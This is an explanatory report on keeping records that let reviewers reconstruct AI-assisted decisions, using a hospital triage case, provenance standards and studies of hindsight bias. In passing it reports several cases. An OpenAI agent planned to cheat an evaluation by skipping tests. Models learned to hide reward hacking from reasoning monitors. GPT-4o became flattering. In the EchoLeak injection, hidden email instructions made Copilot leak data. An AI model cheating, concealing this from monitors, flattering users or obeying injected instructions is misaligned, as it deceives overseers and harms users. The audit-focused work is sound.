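Suppose the hospital does record when staff open letters, and the log has no entry for this one. The missing entry shows a breach only if the log was complete that afternoon.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, illustrates this problem with an invented firm that claims a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the server's log of approvals is complete and contains no approval, so the claim is false. For another, the firm lost an hour of the log while moving its storage. Because a person may have approved that email and the record been lost, Zhao would call it undecidable and report the lost log as a separate failing.

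One proven exception disproves a claim about every email. Supporting the claim is much harder, because the auditor must also rule out emails that nobody logged. Zhao proves that a log written only by the party under audit can't rule them out. That party could have left out a violation without changing anything else in the log, so the same log is consistent with the claim being true or false. Protecting the log against later edits doesn't help if the violation was never recorded.

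The remedy is a second record, kept by a person or system that the first party does not control. In the hospital, the triage software could record when the nurse accepts a grade, while a document server run by another team records when someone opens a letter. If the server's log is complete and shows that the nurse's login did not open the letter before the nurse accepted the grade, the nurse did not follow the rule, unless they used a colleague's login or read a paper copy. The reviewer should check for both.

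Designers can also make missing entries less common. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) presents MedLog, a protocol for recording each use of an AI model in medicine. MedLog opens a record when the model starts, so a failed run still leaves an entry. One of its pilots, which monitored tetanus patients in Ho Chi Minh City, created a record only when the model's predicted probability crossed 50 per cent. A night without entries could therefore mean that the model had found little risk or that it had not run, an ambiguity much like that of Uber's unrecorded spot-checks. The hospital could have its triage software write "letter not opened" whenever a letter goes unopened. Nian and colleagues suggest marking the start and end of each phase for similar reasons, but they regard the measurement problem as unsolved.

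### How much to record

Cobbe and colleagues advise against recording everything to close these gaps, because storage is expensive, the records may expose private information, and reviewers may have too much to sift through. They also warn that a partial record of a problem can mislead people about where the problem lies.

Noori and colleagues describe four pilots whose record volumes varied widely. The tetanus project produced 3,406 records from 15 patients in 289 days. An intensive care unit in Bern produced 223,840 records from 212 patients in 114 days, over a thousand per patient, because the model made a new prediction every five minutes. A New York health system that predicted missed appointments produced 2,914,264 records in about eight months. The Bern team saved space by storing pointers to data already in the hospital's database. This works for a later review only if the hospital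 keeps the original data unchanged.

MedLog allows for a compact record of every use and a detailed one for selected uses. Staff can collect the detail continuously, at random, when something looks risky, or after a major update. They can also keep summaries for longer than the detail. A hospital might set its levels by how much harm a wrong decision could do and how easily someone could reverse it:

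| Decision | If it is wrong | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Sending an appointment reminder | Staff can send another | A compact entry for every message |
| Grading a referral | Nobody may look again for 14 weeks | Full inputs, versions, outputs and human actions |
| Changing the urgency threshold | It affects every later referral | The full record, with reasons and approvals |

The hospital should not use the urgency score to decide which referrals get a detailed record. The patient in this case scored 0.22, so the hospital would have kept the least detail about the referral where it was most needed. Keeping detailed records of a random one in twenty referrals could reveal that the summaries often omit symptoms, but there would be only a 5 per cent chance of having the details for this patient. Even if the hospital had this patient's details, deleting them after 90 days would remove them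 eight days before an appointment at 14 weeks.

Detailed records take staff time and can change how people behave. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners about records kept for accountability. Most of those who reported a change in their organisation thought it positive, but some described colleagues who adjusted the timing or content of records, or falsified them. If the nurse must type a reason for every routine grade in a few seconds, the hospital's records will probably repeat the same sentence several thousand times.

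### What has been tested

The MedLog pilots are good evidence that hospitals can record AI use on a large scale and learn from it. In Bern, the records showed that the model's predicted risk fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as patients' last laboratory results grew older, even among patients who deteriorated within eight hours. A doctor might have found the falling score reassuring. But Noori and colleagues used the records to study models across many patients and did not test whether a reviewer could reconstruct one disputed decision and assign responsibility for it.

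Nian and colleagues tested parts of their framework with tools they built. One tool checks an agent's actions before they take effect and writes a protected record of each. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the seconds a language model often takes to respond. The tool recorded the immediate actor well but not the full chain of delegation behind that actor, so attribution was its weak point, as it is in the hospital's table.

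They also tried to recover responsibility without logs, by hiding statistical signals in the text that agents wrote. After they removed every agent's identity, the method still attributed responsibility correctly about 22 to 24 per cent of the time, compared with at most about 4 per cent for the alternatives. That accuracy is useful when no other evidence survives, but it is far too low to justify blaming anyone. The method also can't restore a field that nobody recorded.

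Nobody has yet shown that the whole framework works on a real system. Nian and colleagues argue that five dimensions suffice, but they have not formally proved it or measured all five together in an audit. They also offer no evidence on what score is good enough, so the hospital has no basis for deciding whether 5/6 is acceptable. Cobbe and colleagues' mapping procedure is a proposal grounded in law. Zhao proves some limits on what records can establish but has not tested the method with auditors.

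### Rehearsing a reconstruction

A hospital can test its own records without waiting for that research. In a rehearsal, two staff members who had no part in a past decision try to reconstruct it from the records alone. They choose the decision at random, preferably from a list that the pipeline didn't produce, such as local family doctors' own lists of the referrals they sent. If they chose from the triage log, they could never pick a referral that was missing from it.

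The reviewers get the questions that the hospital wrote when it mapped the pipeline, and a fixed amount of time, perhaps a day. For each question they write down the answer and the record that supports it. If they can't answer, they write "undecidable" and name the record they would have needed. They talk to the nurse, the consultant and anyone else involved only after they have gone through all the questions.

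The repair depends on the reason for the failure. If no system saved the summary, the hospital needs a new field. If the vendor has the model version but takes three weeks to supply it, the hospital needs a better contract. If the score and the booking are both on file but nothing links them, the systems need a shared reference number. If the reviewers can't tell whether the consultant's signature meant "reviewed" or "released", the hospital may never have decided what it meant. In that case, more logging won't help until the hospital decides.

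The interviews may also reveal that the records are misleading. Reviewers might confidently conclude from the records that the nurse never opens letters, when the nurse actually reads them in another program that keeps no log. Their reconstruction of the decision would then be wrong.

Zhao outlines a related test that the hospital could borrow. Testers take complete records that contain known violations and delete fields or whole logs. They then measure how often reviewers reach the right verdict, how often they correctly answer "undecidable", how often they report a violation that the remaining evidence doesn't support, and how long each check takes. For example, staff could delete the record of a letter being opened and see whether their colleagues accuse the nurse of not opening it.

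One successful rehearsal proves little. Even if staff reconstructed 20 randomly chosen referrals without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as about 14 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The hospital would also need to repeat the rehearsal after a software update, because an update can break a link between two records without anyone noticing.

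## Recording what the AI system did

The hospital's record was weakest for the summary and the score, the two model runs that mattered most. To reconstruct such runs, the hospital needs both a run record and a system history. A run record covers one use of a model, such as summarising one letter. A system history covers the choices behind every run, from selecting the model to changing its instructions. A reviewer might learn from the run record that version 7 of the instructions was in use that afternoon, and from the system history who wrote version 7, how they tested it and who approved it.

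### The record of a single run

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, use "log" for any record generated when someone uses an AI system. It can include inputs, outputs, exchanges with tools, and metadata such as timestamps and error codes. The hospital's run records would need the following:

| What to save | In the hospital case | What a reviewer could check |
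|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact release of each model, not just the product name | Whether an update came between two referrals |
| Full input | The text of the scanned letter, the instructions and any retrieved documents | Whether the symptom reached the model |
| Settings | Limits on length, and how much the wording may vary | Whether a limit cut the summary short |
| Tool calls | Any search of the patient's records, with the reply | Whether a failed search left a gap |
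| Output | The summary as generated, and the score of 0.22 | Whether anyone edited the summary later |
| Stated uncertainty | Any confidence figure or warning | Whether the system flagged a doubt |
| Display | What appeared on the nurse's screen | Whether the warning reached the nurse |

The full input is often much more than the user typed. Software may add earlier letters or a clinical guideline to the model's input without showing them to anyone. The hospital should save the text of these documents, not just links to them, along with any error messages. Dubois and colleagues mention AgentHarm, a test of whether AI agents will carry out harmful tasks. Researchers discovered only later that its error messages contained a folder path with the word "benchmark", which revealed to the model that it was in a test.

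If a model's output determines what happens next, the record must also include the rule that turned that output into an action. Alnasir (2026), in *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows*, points out that knowing one task followed another does not explain why the software chose the second task over the alternatives. He would record at least the model version, the input, the rule or threshold, and the resulting choice. For this referral, the threshold was 0.30 and the resulting choice was "routine". If the model estimates its own uncertainty, that estimate may belong in the record too, because a score of 0.22 with a wide margin of error might have justified a second look.

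The nurse may have seen much less than the system produced, so the hospital needs to save what was on the screen as a separate record. In *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that provenance should cover what each party knew, or could reasonably have been expected to know, before the harm. They include what a party should have known so that nobody can escape responsibility by skipping a safety assessment. A saved screen is good evidence of the information available to the nurse.

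The hospital should not assume that its suppliers will keep any of this. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend storing complete logs for an initial period and keeping them longer if an investigation begins. They report that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some customers could arrange for no storage at all. A supplier with a 30-day limit would have deleted the record of this patient's run long before anyone knew there was anything to investigate.

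### The history of the system

Many of the choices that shaped the summary were made before the letter arrived. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes an audit trail that follows a model from its training data through the choice of a base model, any further training or configuration, the evaluations and the deployment to the monitoring afterwards. Instructions, document indexes and safety filters get version numbers, so a reviewer can find out who changed them and when.

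The trail also records three kinds of human decision. An approval authorises something, such as a dataset, a model version or a wider rollout. A waiver permits a departure from the usual controls, within a stated time or scope. An attestation is a person's statement that something is true, for example that an evaluation is complete. Each entry records who made the decision, their reasons, the systems it applies to, any conditions, and references to the evidence.

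Suppose the hospital had tested its summariser only on cardiology letters and had approved it only for that department. Managers then extended it to every department under a 90-day waiver while staff ran more tests. The tests fell behind schedule, the waiver expired, and the hospital kept using the software in every department. The run record for this patient's letter would look normal. A reviewer would need the evaluation, the approval and the waiver to discover that nobody had authorised using the summariser on this letter.

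Ojewale and colleagues describe a similar invented case, in which a health system uses a model to draft notes after patients' visits. Its safety office notices that abnormal test results are often followed up late and that the doctors involved had often used the drafting tool. Reviewers would want records of the version and templates in use, and of the approvals for expanding the tool beyond a small pilot. They would also want to know how often doctors accepted drafts almost unedited, which they can calculate only if the health system has kept both the drafts and the final notes.

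To show that this is practical, Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source library that records events during training and use, and a command-line tool for entering approvals, waivers and attestations. Each event has identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, so a reviewer can find the history relevant to a run. Sharing these identifiers between organisations is harder. The library shows that engineers can add such records with little extra code, but not that the records help investigators reach better conclusions.

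Ojewale and colleagues also warn that an audit trail establishes the order of events, not their causes. If summaries began to omit symptoms the day after someone changed the instructions, the change is a likely cause, but the omissions could also come from a new referral form that family doctors started using that week.

### Matching the evidence to possible causes

Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes of an incident into three groups and ask what information would help investigators test each one. System factors come from how people built and configured the AI system, including its training data, standing instructions and scaffolding (the code that connects a model to its users and tools). Contextual factors come from the task and its surroundings, such as an unclear request, a broken tool or a misleading web page. Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice information, understand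 it, choose an action or carry it out. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to classify behaviour, without assuming that AI systems think as people do.

| Kind of information | What it includes | Causes it helps to test |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Standing instructions and scaffolding logs | System |
| | User requests and outside information | Contextual |
| | Reasoning traces, outputs and timestamps | All three |
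| System documentation and access | Change logs, training details and scaffolding code | System |
| | Exact configuration and access to the model | All three, mainly by allowing investigators to reconstruct the incident |
| Tool information | Versions, permissions, stored data, state and errors | Contextual |

A reviewer could use this scheme to work out why the hospital's summary left out the symptom. If the scanned text lacked the page of the letter that mentioned the symptom, the cause was contextual. If the model received the whole letter but the instructions limited every summary to two sentences, the reviewer should suspect a system factor. If the instructions asked for all worrying symptoms and the model still omitted this one, the error was cognitive. The summary is identical in all three cases, so the reviewer needs the input and the instructions to tell them apart.

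The groups overlap, and an incident can have causes in each. Ezell and colleagues regard cognitive errors as the result of system and contextual factors, so a reviewer who finds that the model overlooked the symptom should also check whether it had made similar errors in testing.

Ezell and colleagues apply the scheme to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported and Microsoft fixed. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. The email was a contextual factor, and the scaffolding's failure to filter it was a system factor. But public information doesn't show whether the model misclassified the attacker's instructions as the user's, or classified them as malicious and followed them anyway. These two failures might need different fixes, and investigators would need the logs, the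 reasoning traces and the documentation of Copilot's defences to tell which one occurred.

Even a system's own developer can need change logs. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company said that several changes, which had each looked beneficial, may together have caused the problem. An investigator with a record of only the latest change would probably have missed this.

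### Linking the records

A reviewer also needs to know how the items in these records are connected. Data provenance is information about where data came from, where it went and how it was processed. Scientists use it to make results reproducible. Singh and colleagues extend it to accountability with the idea of decision provenance, which focuses more on the connections between systems than on the inner workings of any one algorithm.

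With these connections on record, a reviewer can trace a decision in both directions. They can work backwards from the late appointment through the label, the score and the summary to the letter. If a version of the summariser was faulty, they can also work forwards to every other referral it processed, including those of patients still waiting. Singh and colleagues add that provenance can clear people by providing evidence that they made the right decisions.

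The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, published a standard vocabulary for such links in *PROV-DM* (2013). The model has three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a letter or a score. An activity happens over time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some form of responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity. Agents can be people, organisations or any running software, so the term is much broader than "AI agent".

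Seven core relations connect these types. The hospital's summary and score can be written as a small graph, with each statement below forming one link:

| Relation | Statements in the hospital's graph |
|---|---|
| Used | Summarising used the referral letter; scoring used the summary |
| WasGeneratedBy | The summary was generated by summarising; the score was generated by scoring |
| WasInformedBy | Scoring was informed by summarising, because it used something that summarising had produced |
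| WasDerivedFrom | The summary was derived from the letter; the score was derived from the summary |
| WasAssociatedWith | Summarising was associated with the language model; scoring was associated with the vendor's model |
| WasAttributedTo | The summary was attributed to the language model; the score was attributed to the vendor's model |
| ActedOnBehalfOf | Both models acted on behalf of the hospital |

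The graph has no link showing that scoring used the letter, so anyone who consulted the graph before changing the threshold could have seen that the score depended entirely on the summary. To extend the graph to the label "routine", the hospital would add an activity that used the score and the 0.30 threshold to generate it. Each version of the threshold would be a separate entity, much as W3C treats a car in Boston and the same car in Cambridge as two entities. The hospital could record the language model's instructions as what PROV calls a plan, a set of intended steps attached to the link between an agent and an activity.

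In PROV, an activity can use an entity without the result being derived from it. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes some paint and never applies it to the canvas. Similarly, a log might show that the model received both pages of the letter, but not that the second page influenced the summary. PROV does not specify how to decide whether one thing was derived from another, so whoever creates the record has to judge.

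The last row of the table also involves a judgement. In PROV, an agent that delegates work retains some responsibility for the outcome. The hospital could record that the scoring model acted for the hospital, which bought it, or that the model acted for the vendor, which in turn acted for the hospital. The second version draws attention to the vendor. A reviewer should treat either version as a claim by whoever drew the graph and compare it with the contract.

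### Decisions, completed work and later changes

Even a complete graph may not show which of the linked documents governed a decision. *Correct Is Not Governed* (Salas, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of provenance that an organisation needs for work done by AI agents. It uses "decision provenance" more narrowly than Singh and colleagues do, to mean the rules and accepted facts that governed an action, not documents that the system only retrieved. If the triage software had retrieved both the current threshold and a draft proposal for 0.35, a record of decision provenance in this sense would show which one it applied.

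Execution provenance links each required task to evidence that a person or system completed it. An agent's own report of success is not enough. For example, if the summariser reports "entire letter processed", the hospital could check this by comparing the number of pages received with the number scanned. Failed attempts stay on record even after a later attempt succeeds.

Change provenance records which earlier decisions and tasks depended on a rule or fact that has since changed. Suppose the hospital finds that one version of the summariser often omits symptoms. Staff could use this record to find and review the grades that relied on that version, without reopening every referral from that year.

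Salas built a system called MATRIX to keep these records and compared it with simpler workflows on small invented tasks. The workflows often reached the same outcomes, but the simpler ones sometimes cited documents that did not govern the case or accepted unsupported claims that work was complete. When a rule changed in one test, MATRIX reduced repeated tasks from 18 to 3 over three runs, and both workflows stayed up to date.

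Salas also tested MATRIX's rule for refusing to decide when required documents were missing, using cases prepared separately from the rule. At first the rule caught every incomplete case but also blocked every complete one. Salas concludes that software can enforce a bad rule perfectly. He wrote most of the tasks himself, so the results are better evidence that the three kinds of record can be built than that they would help a real hospital.

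### Reconstructing contributions from transcripts

In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct who contributed what in real work. One scientist and a team of AI agents used an X-ray facility at Brookhaven National Laboratory to study films of tiny particles. One agent led the team, and others operated the instrument, analysed data, chose where to measure next and produced reports. Over three sessions and more than 50 active hours, the scientist and agents exchanged 4,794 messages, and the system kept them all.

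An audit program based on a language model then worked through the transcripts in several steps:

1. Two model raters labelled the main purpose of each message, such as an idea, a decision or a question, without seeing who had sent it.
2. Two separate passes extracted the individual ideas, decisions, findings and corrections. If only one pass found an item, at least two of three further checks had to confirm it.
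3. The program linked these items to each other, for instance a decision to the idea it adopted. Each link also needed two votes out of three.
4. It connected decisions to changes in the computer code, using saved copies of the text before and after each edit.

The amount of text a participant writes can be a misleading guide to how many decisions they make. In these sessions, the scientist wrote less than 1 per cent of the text, measured in tokens, but made 31 to 38 per cent of the decisions, depending on the session. Between 44 and 52 per cent of all decisions drew on another participant's ideas or evidence. There were 392 corrections in total, and in each session between 59 and 68 per cent of corrections involved at least two participants in making, catching or fixing the error. A reviewer who identified only who made each mistake would therefore miss much of how the team handled it.

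In one case, a scientist wanted an instrument to be able to move in steps as small as 0.01 mm. The lead agent checked the setting and confirmed it, but the scientist saw on a plot that the measurements were still 0.05 mm apart, and another agent then corrected the code. A log of the setting alone would have been accurate but misleading. The hospital could have the same problem if its settings page listed a threshold that the triage software wasn't applying.

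To check the labels, Luthra and colleagues gave samples to human annotators and to two models from OpenAI, a different company from the one whose model ran the audit. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is the share of items on which two raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which we would expect them to agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

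| What the raters judged | Audit program and humans | Audit program and OpenAI models | Between humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose of a message | 0.44 and 0.48 | 0.68 to 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Whether an item was operational, or about method or science | 0.65, with one annotator | 0.91 | Not reported |

The message sample deliberately included difficult cases, and the people agreed with the program about as well as they agreed with each other. But the models agreed with one another more than with people, possibly because they share a way of reading the instructions that people do not. A second model is therefore a weaker check than it may seem. Human annotators also agreed poorly on whether a message contained real interpretation or judgement, with kappas of 0.22 to 0.38, so the study's estimate that 61 to 67 per cent of messages did is rough.

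The test most relevant to an incident review checked whole chains, such as the path from an error to the person who caught it and the fix. A chain passed only if every link was right, including who got the credit. The OpenAI models confirmed 79 to 94 per cent of the chains they checked, and a human annotator confirmed 62 to 86 per cent. When Luthra and colleagues counted only chains that both OpenAI models had confirmed, the share of decisions drawing on others was still 37 to 46 per cent, so the broad pattern held up, although any individual chain is much less certain. A hospital could use such a program to find the relevant messages, but a person should read them before anyone attributes an error to the nurse.

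The study had unusually good records because the scientist directed the agents in writing, whereas hospital staff also talk in corridors. Even so, the researchers had not logged how much reasoning effort the agents' model was set to use in the first session. In the second session, the lead agent was set to hold only a fifth as much text at once, and the system condensed its earlier conversation 21 times, compared with once or twice in the other sessions. Luthra and colleagues suggest this may be why other agents corrected it so often. For long runs, the hospital should save the condensed text that the model received, because the full transcript would include material no longer available to it.

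### What a reasoning trace can establish

A reasoning trace can look like the best evidence in the file because it appears to explain the output in plain language, and sometimes it is very useful. Ezell and colleagues cite 2025 research by Baker and colleagues in which an OpenAI agent's trace showed a plan to cheat on an evaluation by skipping tests of its code. If the agent then skips the tests, the trace and the actions support each other.

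But the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the answer, as Ezell and colleagues also note. Training can widen the gap. Baker and colleagues found that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating can lead it to hide the behaviour.

Google later did something similar by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with reward hacking, or getting a good score without properly doing the task, became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26 per cent more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model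 did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the model's reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. The affected run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so we can't infer from its figures how often other models conceal hacks. At the end of the run, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks, so reading traces would have caught many of them, but a trace that didn't mention hacking would have been poor evidence that none had occurred.

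In the hospital case, a trace would be most reliable as evidence of what the model had received. If the trace mentions the symptom, and the symptom appears only on the second page of the letter, then the second page reached the model. If the trace also calls the symptom "probably minor", that suggests why the summary left it out, and the reviewer could check this against summaries of similar letters. If the trace doesn't mention the symptom, the reviewer can't conclude that the page was missing. The system history should also note whether the developer trained the model under penalties on its reasoning, because this affects how much a reviewer can rely on a clean trace. The hospital would have to get this information from the vendor.

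### What a rerun can establish

Only a saved copy of the original summary can show whether the summariser left out the symptom or the nurse deleted it. Running the letter through the summariser again may produce a different summary even if nothing else has changed, because a language model usually chooses each piece of text at random from several likely options. So a rerun that includes the symptom would not prove that the original did too, or that the nurse deleted a line.

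Much else may have changed as well. Alnasir lists the things on which a model's output may depend, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), the way software prepares and divides up the text, the random seeds that determine the choices, and small differences in how hardware does arithmetic. Ezell and colleagues would give investigators the same model version and runtime environment as in the incident. For a useful rerun, the hospital or its suppliers would need to keep:

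- the model itself, or guaranteed access to that exact version
- the complete input, in the order in which the model received it
- the instructions, settings and random seed
- the scaffolding and any software that prepared the text
- every reply from a tool, and the state of the tool at the time
- the original output, for comparison

Tool calls are particularly hard to reproduce. If an agent searched the patient's records in March, the same search in July may return different results. Investigators can rerun the agent with the saved results instead, but this works only while it makes the same requests, because they have no saved result for a new search.

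If the hospital can't reproduce the exact output, it can still run the same version many times and count how often the summary omits the symptom. If 30 of 100 runs omit it, the original omission was not a rare error, and other patients with similar letters are probably at risk. If all 100 summaries include the symptom, the true omission rate under those conditions could still be as high as about 3 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. That result would also be a reason to check whether the original run used a different input or version from the one on file.

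The vendor's scoring model may be easier to test. If it involves no random choices, the same version should give the saved summary a score of 0.22 again, or very close to it. A score of 0.41 would suggest that the hospital had saved the wrong text, the wrong version or incomplete settings. Reviewers should run this check before they change the input to test possible causes. Until the model reproduces the original score, they can't tell whether a different result comes from their change or from a fault in the record.

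## Recording what people judged and why

The hospital's software can record that the triage nurse accepted "routine" and what was on the screen at the time, but only the nurse can explain the decision. If nobody asks until the review, the nurse will answer months later, knowing about the late diagnosis. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it was once you know it. It could make the nurse remember a faint doubt as a strong one and convince a reviewer that anyone would have had the same doubt.

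### Why memory cannot replace a record

Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, reported three experiments with students in Israel. In the first, about 370 students read short accounts of real events, such as a nineteenth-century war between British and Gurkha forces. Each account came with four possible outcomes. Some students did not learn how the event had ended. The others read an extra sentence that presented one of the four outcomes as the true one, and for most groups this sentence was false. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the account. These are the average estimates from one group of 100 students who read about the war:

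| What students were told | British victory | Gurkha victory | Stalemate, no peace settlement | Stalemate with a settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33.8% | 21.3% | 32.3% | 12.3% |
| British victory | **57.2%** | 14.3% | 15.3% | 13.4% |
| Gurkha victory | 30.3% | **38.4%** | 20.4% | 10.5% |
| Stalemate, no settlement | 25.7% | 17.0% | **48.0%** | 9.9% |
| Stalemate with a settlement | 33.0% | 15.8% | 24.3% | **27.0%** |

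In all 24 such comparisons across the events, students who had been told an outcome rated it as more likely than students who had been told nothing, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students who thought the British had won gave much more weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution after sharp reverses. Similarly, a reviewer who knows about the late diagnosis may see a short summary as an obvious warning sign.

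Fischhoff recognised that some of this shift could be reasonable, because people can learn about a situation from its outcome. So in the second experiment he asked 80 students to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome. Their estimates still shifted by 9.2 points. In the third, 94 students guessed what other students, who did not know the outcome, had answered, and the shift was 8.7 points. Neither figure was significantly smaller than 10.8. If reviewers behave like these students, telling them to ignore the outcome will achieve little. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's own review of the field, concludes that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct their earlier perspective might reduce it.

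Attempts to repeat the 1975 work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. In the successful one, Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 890 people in 2021 and found a fairly large effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (*Hindsight Bias*, 2025) tried the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil. They found no significant difference, and an effect of only 0.12 when they pooled all the comparisons. The other failed study may not be independent of this one, since it also examined depressive symptoms and reported its main result in almost the same words.

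Hindsight bias is well supported by other research too. Roese and Vohs (2012), in a review also called *Hindsight Bias*, counted more than 800 papers on it, in fields that include medical diagnosis, auditing and labour disputes. Still, 10.8 points is not a reliable guide to how much the bias would shift a hospital reviewer's judgment. Roese and Vohs also explain when hindsight is useful. The hospital should use what it learned from the late diagnosis to improve its summaries, but it should not judge the nurse as if the nurse had known it too.

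*I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) is the study most relevant to the nurse's own memory, because its participants recalled predictions they had really made. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, students in Israel estimated the probability of 15 possible outcomes of a visit, such as a meeting with Mao. Two weeks to several months after the visit, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to remember their estimates, or to reconstruct any they had forgotten. The students then marked which events they believed had happened. In all, 116 students completed both stages.

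About three-quarters of them generally remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened. The proportion was 67 per cent after two weeks and 84 per cent after three to six months, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Fischhoff and Beyth fitted a line to the typical answers for these events:

remembered probability = 54 + 0.37 × original probability

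On this line, a student who had given an event a 20 per cent chance would remember having given it about 61 per cent. Some points come from five or fewer estimates, so the line is only a rough summary. For events the students believed had not happened, the bias was weaker and could have been due to chance.

Writing a prediction down did not seem to protect people's memory of it. Other students, who made no predictions before the visits, estimated afterwards what they would have predicted and showed much the same bias. This comparison was less sensitive, because Fischhoff and Beyth had to measure those students against other people's predictions. But it suggests that a nurse who noted down a judgment in March may misremember it in July as easily as a nurse who wrote nothing. Reviewers should therefore read the note before interviewing the nurse, and show it to the nurse during the interview.

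### What police decision logs contain

In a decision log, a person records each decision when they make it, along with their reasons and what they expect to happen. Detectives who lead serious crime investigations in the UK have to keep one. They write in a numbered book, give each decision its own page, and time, date and sign every entry.

In *Analysing decision logs to understand decision-making in serious crime investigations*, Dando and Ormerod (2017) report what they describe as the first empirical study of these logs. They examined 60 logs from two police forces, including 28 from murder investigations. They counted an entry as a decision only if it concerned the crime, stated a preferred action and gave a reason, so the study cannot show how often detectives recorded a decision without a reason. Two other researchers recoded a fifth of the logs and agreed almost perfectly with the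 original coding, with kappas above 0.93.

Dando and Ormerod drew each investigation as a branching diagram of hypotheses. A detective could move sideways to a rival explanation, such as from murder to accident, or downwards to a narrower version of the same explanation, such as murder by a stranger. A ratio of sideways to downward moves above 1 suggests that the detective was weighing alternatives, while a ratio below 1 suggests satisficing, or settling for the first explanation that seems good enough. Dando and Ormerod compared seven detectives who had led investigations for at least five years with seven who had done so for three years or less.

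| Average in each part of the log | At least five years | Three years or less |
|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses, first quarter | 2.84 | 1.38 |
| New sources of evidence, first quarter | 3.09 | 3.96 |
| New sources of evidence, last quarter | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Sideways to downward moves, first quarter | 1.29 | 0.61 |
| Sideways to downward moves, last quarter | 1.32 | 0.84 |

The experienced detectives recorded about twice as many hypotheses early on as their less experienced colleagues, and returned to alternatives near the end. Some later explained that they had deliberately saved an obvious test as a final check just before charging a suspect. The less experienced detectives opened more sources of evidence at the start. Dando and Ormerod, who also read the logs, interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. That is plausible but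 tentative, because each group had only seven detectives.

Individual cases show more clearly how a log can help a reviewer. In one, police found a man dead in a park with head injuries, and the detective in charge treated the death as murder by a stranger. A pathologist reported that the wounds were consistent with a fall, but the detective wrote in the log that the pathologist's contribution was unreliable and should be ignored. A new detective took over, noted that the cause of death was unclear and listed several explanations, including a fall. The death turned out to be an accident. Without the log, a reviewer might have learned that the first detective pursued the wrong theory, but not that the detective had dismissed evidence against it.

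In another case, involving a woman who had disappeared, writing may have helped the detectives themselves. An entry made ten months into the investigation noted that her husband had phoned two witnesses to ask where she was, and had then told them that she was visiting a friend. The police had known this for some time, but the contradiction became obvious once somebody recorded both facts in the same entry. They later declared the husband a suspect. Dando and Ormerod think that recording the evidence triggered the change, although the detectives were reviewing the whole case at the time and might have noticed the contradiction anyway.

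A log doesn't show what a detective considered but did not write down. Less experienced detectives may have thought of just as many explanations but left some out to avoid looking unsure, or they may have lacked time. Dando and Ormerod call their findings preliminary for these reasons. They also think the logs discourage detectives from considering alternatives by putting the decision before the rationale, and they suggest a format for listing several hypotheses before deciding.

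### Why reasons go missing under pressure

Detectives working on a murder usually have weeks to make decisions, but a police commander at a siege may have minutes, and the triage nurse is more like the commander. In 2014 a gunman took hostages in the Lindt Café in Sydney, and the coroner who investigated the deaths found deficiencies in how the New South Wales police had recorded their decisions. In *Capturing Real Time Decisions and Their Supporting Rationale in High-Risk Policing Environments*, Whitnall (2021), a Queensland police officer, examined whether commanders elsewhere had the same problem. He interviewed nine commanders from his own force about critical incidents they had chosen.

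All nine commanders mentioned handwritten notes and body-worn cameras, and eight mentioned police radio, which automatically records what people say over it. But they mostly recorded what they had decided and when, and seldom why. One pointed out that the radio recording would include his decisions but not his reasons. Another used a junior officer as a scribe, but events moved too fast for the scribe to write down the commander's reasoning. A third disliked looking down at a notebook when he was supposed to be watching the incident. None of them had listened to the radio recordings of the incidents they described.

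Two commanders who had trained as negotiators used a more promising method. They briefly stepped away from the command post and spoke their reasons into a voice recorder. Other commanders had the same equipment, but Whitnall concluded that explaining a decision aloud is a skill people need to learn. It also takes time that commanders don't always have.

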